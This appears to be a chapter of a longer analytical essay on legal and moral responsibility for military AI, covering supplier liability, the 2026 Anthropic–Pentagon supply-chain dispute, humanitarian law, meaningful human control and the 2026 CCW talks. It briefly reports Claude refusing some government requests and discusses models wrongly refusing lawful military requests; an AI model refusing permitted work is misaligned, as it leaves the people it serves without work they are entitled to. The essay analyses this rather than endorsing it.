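Prosecutors can charge someone who supplies the means for a crime with *aiding and abetting* it. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy to death because their firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz and they knew that the SS was using it to kill people. Dutch courts convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical that it used to make mustard gas in the 1980s.

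These men knew what their customers were doing. A company that sells AI to an army usually knows only that some of its users may commit crimes. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a company that sells software for profit rarely has that purpose. The Yugoslavia tribunal generally required only that the person knew their help assisted a crime. Neither court could try a company, so a prosecutor would have to show what a particular executive knew or wanted.

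Victims can sue a company for money instead, but this is also difficult. According to *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, people harmed by an autonomous weapon would have to bring a case in a distant country, prove that a complicated machine was defective, and overcome the legal protections of military suppliers. A fund that paid victims without proof of fault would avoid these problems but would not establish who did wrong.

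In the United States, suppliers rely on the *government contractor defence*. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he couldn't open an escape hatch that swung outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets these conditions:

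- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

This defence fits a purpose-built drone better than a language model. A military engineer can approve the dimensions of a hatch, but nobody writes a precise specification for everything a model may do, and its developer makes most of the choices during training. A court might therefore find that the government never approved the behaviour that caused the harm.

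Suppliers have a second legal protection, which applies to combat. Families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner sued the makers of the ship's weapon system, and an appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. The judges reasoned that American law imposes no duty of care towards people the armed forces attack in combat, even by mistake, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would create one indirectly. The families of the children killed in Minab would probably face the same obstacle if they sued an American software company.

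A reasonable argument for these protections is that if suppliers had to pay for every wartime mistake, they would charge the government more or refuse to sell, and judges would have to review decisions made in battle. But the protections remove most of the financial pressure to make a military system safer for people on the other side, so in practice the limits developers set themselves matter more than the threat of a lawsuit.

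### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tried to limit military use of the model by contract. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The policy for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

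In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

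Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's undisputed description of the meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

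Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the bombing of Iran began hours later, with the help of Anthropic's tools.

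In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not meet the law's definition, which requires that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and noted that it was free to choose its supplier.

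On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, even if it does so "with noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he described the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail.

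Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

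Both designation rulings can stand because the laws use different definitions. The judges' views of the motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the majority in Washington found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

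On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and the case was still open that month. On November 20, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the companies in the Pentagon's supply chain build weapons, and that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and "battlefield management applications" (interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). RedState, whose coverage generally favours the government, reports instead that Anthropic has permitted weapons development.

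The government has kept some ties with Anthropic. By December 1 the company was offering its cyber-security model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted public-sector teams in the United States, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

### How much a developer can control

The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently, which matters for the company's moral responsibility as well as its legal position. Lin found it undisputed that once the military installs a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Anthropic had a contractual ban on autonomous warfare but no technical way to enforce it. Katsas, however, wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

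Both descriptions may be partly right, because training happens before delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after installation, but the appeals court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Claude had also refused some government requests. One 2025 incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

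If Anthropic can't enforce its limits after delivery, it can't be blamed for failing to stop a particular strike, though it can be blamed for supplying a customer that it expected to break the contract. If it can train a model to refuse unlawful attacks, it has more power to prevent harm and a stronger duty to try. But the model might also refuse lawful requests. If it wrongly refused 1 in 1,000, an air campaign that made 20,000 lawful requests would meet about 20 refusals, and one of them might leave troops without help.

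### Who should set the limits

In a democracy, voters can remove a government that fights badly, but they can't remove a company's chief executive. This is the best argument for the Pentagon's position, and it applies whether or not the executive has good judgement. A company allowed to forbid autonomous weapons this year might forbid support for an unpopular ally next year. A military also buys from many suppliers. If an operation depends on ten of them, and each independently has a 5% chance of withholding something important, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

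Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. Michael claimed in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed something close to this by suggesting that officers call the company "in real time" to ask for an exception to its limits. Such a call would be absurd in an attack that leaves six minutes to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

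A company's right to refuse rests partly on conscience. Citizens don't have to help with a killing they think is wrong just because the government was elected, and neither do the people who run a company. Developers also know things that officials may not. Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare was a technical judgement about his own product, of the kind Oppenheimer's panel was qualified to make. "All lawful uses" gives less protection than it appears to if the law is old, or if the department that wants the weapon also writes the rules for using it.

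The two principles conflict less when a company refuses to sell than when it sells with conditions. *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy*, in the Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic was entitled to decide whom to supply and the Pentagon to "quietly move on" to another vendor. It also accuses Anthropic of campaigning against Pentagon policies that didn't exist. On this middle view, the government keeps control of the war and the company keeps control of its own work. The designation went further than moving on, because it also barred other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

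The middle view works less well if only one company has the model that the army needs, because that company's refusal is then close to a veto. An elected government could reasonably compel such a company in an emergency, but that is a reason for Congress to pass a clear law rather than for a secretary to stretch an existing one. Congress, which is also elected, could instead forbid the uses that Anthropic refused to support. Military opinion is also divided, since former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case.

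### What other companies accepted

The Pentagon did find other suppliers. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the move was nearly finished in September. This supports the argument that a rival will supply whatever one company refuses, although the move took more than half a year, longer than the bombing of Iran.

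OpenAI announced its own classified deal the day after Hegseth's announcement and claimed limits much like Anthropic's. The table relies on Judge Lin's order for Anthropic and on an analysis by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, for the other two companies.

| Company | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance at home |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prohibited lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited for Americans |
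| OpenAI | Prohibited where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of private information |
| xAI | No restriction | No restriction |

OpenAI's public description of its terms is stricter than that contract language. Under principles it published in July, its contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company also supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses of AI, and says its role is to help inform decisions about such uses, not to make them alone.

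Google has moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. In 2018 it was working on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software used in Iran. After thousands of its employees signed a protest letter, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. Maven continued with Palantir and other companies. Google dropped the promise from its principles in February 2025.

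Even Anthropic's limits would rule out only some of the four reference cases. They allow Case A, in which people approve each target, so they would not have prevented a mistake like the one at Minab. They forbid the swarm in Case B and presumably the launch in Case D. It isn't clear whether they forbid Case C, because the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, but a blackout that kills hospital patients might count as lethal autonomous warfare.

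OpenAI's contract language would forbid the swarm only if some law or policy required a human to control it. Lawfare says the main safeguard is a Pentagon directive that Hegseth can rewrite, and in June the White House had already ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons.

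## What the law forbids and what human control requires

A contract that allows "all lawful uses" of an AI model forbids only what the law forbids. International humanitarian law applies to every side in a war, whatever its cause, so an attack meant to end the war has to follow the same rules as any other. Nearly every government at war wants to end the war on its own terms, so an exception for that aim would excuse unlawful attacks by both sides.

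The idea that harsh methods are humane because they shorten wars is old. Francis Lieber, a jurist who wrote a code of conduct for the Union army in 1863, held that "sharp wars are brief". His code let a commander refuse to take prisoners if guarding them would endanger his own force's survival. Later treaties dropped that exception. In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg ruled that military necessity does not justify breaking a rule unless the rule itself allows for it. The Pentagon's law of war manual likewise permits measures needed to defeat the enemy "as quickly and efficiently as possible" only if the law of war does not prohibit them.

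### The rules on attacks

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but many of its rules still bind them as custom, meaning practice that states accept as law. An attack must pass all of the following tests.

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids making civilians the object of attack, even in reprisal for the enemy's crimes. It also forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. A government that threatens to destroy a city unless the enemy surrenders may therefore break the law just by making the threat.

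**Indiscriminate attacks.** The same article forbids attacks that aren't aimed at a specific military objective, and the use of weapons that can't be aimed at one or whose effects can't be limited. It also forbids an air force to treat a whole city as one target just because the city contains several separate barracks and depots.

Article 40 forbids denying quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening this, or fighting on that basis. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight, provided they do not resist or try to escape. If a patrol captures soldiers and can't take them back to its own lines, it must release them.

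The proportionality rule forbids excessive civilian harm even when the target is military. A commander may weigh only a "concrete and direct" military advantage against that harm.

**Precautions.** Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

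The strike in the lesser-evil argument, which kills 50,000 people so that 300,000 do not die, fails the first test if the 50,000 are its target. In that case, the law does not call for comparing the two numbers. If the target is an army headquarters inside the city, the commander has to weigh the civilian deaths against the value of destroying that headquarters.

The military advantage expected from an attack must be "concrete and direct", which excludes speculative or remote gains. A defender of the strike could argue that no military advantage is greater than ending the war, and several states do hold that a commander may count the advantage of an attack as a whole, rather than of each bomb. But a forecast that a shocked cabinet will give in is both speculative and remote, and it is a forecast about politics. There is no agreed limit on the number of civilian deaths that destroying a headquarters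 can justify, but very few lawyers would accept 50,000.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued an advisory opinion at the General Assembly's request on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. Advisory opinions don't bind states but are highly influential. The judges found no rule that banned nuclear weapons completely, but they all agreed that any use must comply with humanitarian law.

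The judges split seven to seven on the main conclusion, and the court's president decided it with his casting vote. The conclusion says that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that the court could not decide whether it would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened a state's survival. Three of the seven judges who voted against it wanted the court to declare nuclear weapons unlawful in every case, so the tie doesn't mean that half the judges thought they were usually lawful.

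The open question could mean two things. One is that some nuclear strikes might satisfy the ordinary rules. Britain gave the court the examples of a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area. The other is that a state facing destruction may break the rules, which resembles Walzer's supreme emergency. Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who dissented, pointed out that even the nuclear powers had not asked for such an exception. They had accepted that a lawful strike must be in self-defence and comply with humanitarian law.

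Neither meaning makes the machine in Case D lawful, because its launch rule applies whether or not its owner's survival is at stake. If its weapons are chemical or biological, the owner's survival is irrelevant, because separate treaties ban those weapons outright. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons too, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### The rules applied to the four cases

| Case | Main legal problem | Could it be lawful? |
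|---|---|---|
| A: air campaign | Verifying each target at high speed | Yes, if officers really check the targets |
| B: drone swarm | Soldiers who surrender, and civilians nearby | Perhaps, briefly and far from civilians |
| C: cyber attack | Civilians depend on the same networks | In part, against the military's own supply |
| D: weapons of mass destruction | Killing a city's inhabitants | Not against a city |

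In Case A, much depends on what counts as "feasible". An officer defending a base against incoming missiles may have seconds to check a target, and the law doesn't require more. A state that plans its own offensive chooses when to start and how many people check the target list, so it would have a much harder time arguing that a proper check wasn't feasible.

The swarm in Case B may lawfully attack soldiers who are asleep or retreating. The difficulty arises when soldiers surrender. No rule requires a pilot to land and take prisoners, but a pilot who sees soldiers surrendering must not bomb them. A commander who releases a swarm knowing that it ignores signals of surrender comes close to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

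The duty to call off an attack is also hard to reconcile with a swarm that nobody can recall. Its owner could argue that the duty never arises, because nothing "becomes apparent" when nobody is watching. That argument is reasonable for a shell in flight, but not for a swarm that may search for targets for days. If it were accepted for swarms, an army could escape the duty by building weapons it can't monitor.

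For Case C, lawyers must first decide whether a cyber operation is an "attack", since the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence. Most accept that it is one if it can be expected to kill people or damage equipment, but they disagree about an operation that only switches things off. If it is an attack, the power grid is a lawful target only where it contributes to the enemy's military action and disabling it brings a definite military advantage. Suppose 15 of a country's 200 substations supply its headquarters and air defences. An attacker that can shut down those 15 has no legal basis for shutting down the other 185, and must still count the patients who will die in hospitals that the 15 also supply.

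The rule in Case D contains none of these tests. A machine that only compares total deaths counts a conscript, a child and a member of a missile crew equally. Its designers could add the legal tests, but the machine would have to reject many launches that it predicts would result in fewer deaths.

### What meaningful human control means

None of these rules explicitly says that a person must make the decision. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako argues that they require it indirectly, because judging whether harm is excessive means weighing lives against a military need in a particular place, while software applies measures that somebody chose earlier. Mako also relies on the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific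 rule applies. Opponents answer that the clause is too general to create a detailed rule about weapons, and that a commander can do the weighing before releasing a weapon.

*Meaningful human control* is the standard that supporters of new rules usually propose. It requires people to have enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene in the use of force. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, but governments have never agreed on what "meaningful" means. Breaking the standard into four parts makes it easier to test.

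The first part is *understanding the system*. Testers could show a commander recordings of 100 scenes, ask which people and vehicles the weapon would attack in each, and compare the answers with what the weapon does. A commander who gets 60 right doesn't understand the weapon well enough to predict what it will do once released, even if its designers do.

*Limits on time and area* reduce a weapon's opportunities to make mistakes. Suppose a swarm comes across two civilians per square kilometre every hour and wrongly attacks 1% of them. Over 4 square kilometres for half an hour, it meets four civilians, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.04. Over 400 square kilometres for a day, the swarm meets 19,200 civilians and wrongly attacks about 192, even though its software is the same. A short mission also leaves less time for the facts the commander relied on to change.

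*Time to judge* matters most in Case A. Mako cites reports that Israeli officers in Gaza spent an average of 20 seconds approving each AI-generated target, and that about 10% of the targets were errors. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours, while spending ten minutes on each would take nearly seven days of continuous work. Mako doubts that human control will prevent violations in a large campaign, because a 20-second check satisfies a rule that a human must approve every strike.

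The last part, *power to stop*, is measured by how long an order takes to work. If a swarm makes 30 attacks a minute and a recall signal takes ten minutes to get through jamming, the swarm will make 300 more attacks after the commander orders the recall.

These parts can sometimes substitute for each other. Many homing missiles cannot be recalled, but there is little need to recall one that flies for a minute towards a ship in open sea. Case B has no recall either, so it could meet the standard only with very tight limits on time and area, which would make it less able to defeat an army. In Case D the leaders could understand the machine perfectly and still lack control, because nobody judges the situation on the day of the launch.

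### The American standard

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a different phrase from "human control". The version described here, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. In June 2026 the White House allowed 90 days for an update. That period has ended, so a new text may change some of what follows.

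| Part of human control | What the 2023 directive requires |
|---|---|
| Understanding the system | Realistic tests, trained operators and controls they can readily understand |
| Limits on time and area | The weapon keeps to the limits its commander intended, or stops or asks for further input |
| Time to judge | No minimum, only "appropriate" judgement |
| Power to stop | Clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions |

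The directive is more specific than most proposals for meaningful human control and includes a procedure for enforcing its terms. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or a base. The swarm in Case B would need both approvals.

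The two standards differ on when a person has to exercise judgement. Meaningful human control, as most of its supporters understand it, concerns particular attacks. American officials have argued that people also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, test it and decide where to send it. The United States told a UN meeting in 2016 that its standard was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the situation, according to Just Security. That flexibility is reasonable for a ship's gun that has to stop a missile in seconds. But it also means a general who carefully considered releasing a swarm might have exercised enough judgement, even though nobody considered any of the people it killed.

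Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguous wording from the 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, whose experiments on automation bias appear earlier, was then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive is also only policy, and the deputy secretary can waive its senior reviews for "urgent military need". A chance to end a war would be an obvious example. The targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 goes further and says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to NDTV, the doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

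American allies have chosen similarly flexible words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and that NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. British doctrine also uses the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", but explains it as human involvement that suits the context. An army can therefore use that phrase and still keep the flexibility of the American wording.

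### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. In October 2026, India told a UN committee that humans should make this decision, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

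In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a broader resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the systems that command nuclear weapons until they eliminate those weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

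The UN's account of the vote does not say why states voted against the resolution. France, Britain and the United States had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so they were probably not voting against that principle. They may have objected to the resolution's scope, because it covers command, control and communications systems as a whole, not just the decision to launch, and nuclear powers keep those systems secret. They may also have disliked a demand that treats eliminating their weapons as the goal. Russia and North Korea may have had different objections.

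These promises would rule out Case D on their ordinary meaning, but leaders who switched on such a machine could claim that they had kept control by approving its launch rule in advance. To exclude this, a promise would have to require a person to decide at the time of the launch, as the Soviet Perimeter system reportedly required of its officers. Neither the 2024 statement nor the resolution is legally binding, and neither provides for inspections.

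### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, to discuss binding rules for other autonomous weapons. The meeting was a five-yearly review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The CCW regulates particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a protocol.

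Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

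On October 29, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move on to negotiations. Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states abstained. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans for the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant CCW committee, suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

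A majority that large would win almost any vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

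Accounts of the European position conflict. Before the conference, The Straits Times reported that Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it would be binding. IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, citing The Guardian, reports that Britain, France and Germany opposed a binding law, as did Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It describes China and Iran as open to a new protocol. A government that accepted a timetable but wanted to settle the legal form later could fit more than one of these descriptions.

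The delegates reached a compromise before dawn on Saturday, November 21. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is for states to "develop" an instrument instead. English-language reports give the verb as "elaborate". A group of government experts has two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, and the group must also work by consensus.

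Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Brazil was one of the seven states that wanted negotiations, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

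Even a binding protocol would cover only some of the four reference cases, and the talks matter most for Case B. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so the nuclear version of Case D falls outside it. In Case A a person approves each target, so the weapons are not autonomous. It is unclear whether states would treat the software in Case C as a weapon.

### Whether the world needs a treaty

The first argument for relying on existing law is that it already applies to every weapon, including ones that nobody has invented. Additional Protocol I also requires its members to review whether each new weapon would be lawful. A new treaty written around the technology of 2026 could soon be out of date, or could ban a drone that harms fewer civilians than the artillery an army would use instead. The states with the most advanced weapons might not join, which could put the states that did at a disadvantage.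 Inspectors would also struggle to check limits that exist only in software. By the American account, people approved the target in the strike on the school in Minab, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules leave too much to the commander's judgement. Whether releasing a swarm was lawful depends on what the commander expected it to do, which outsiders can usually investigate only after people have died. A rule that every swarm must have a working recall signal and a fixed time limit is easier to apply. Engineers can build to it, lawyers can check compliance before a war, and soldiers know when an order breaks it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, adds a moral reason. She told NPR, in *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026), that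 letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

Specific bans have sometimes restrained armies when general rules had not. Armies kept laying anti-personnel mines even though indiscriminate attacks were already unlawful. After states agreed to ban the mines in 1997, the open trade in them almost stopped for many years, even among states that never joined the treaty. States also banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had put them into wide use. But in 2025, five members of the mine treaty that border Russia decided to leave because they thought they might need mines to stop an invasion. A government could leave a treaty on drone swarms for the same reason.

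On balance, the argument for a treaty is stronger for the swarm than for the other cases. Existing law already prohibits destroying a city, as in Case D, and the hasty approvals in Case A break a duty that armies already have. The law is much less clear about how long a swarm may hunt, over how large an area, and whether someone must be able to call it back. States could settle those three points without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy. Willing states could avoid the CCW's veto by making an agreement outside it, as they did with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The agreement would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.
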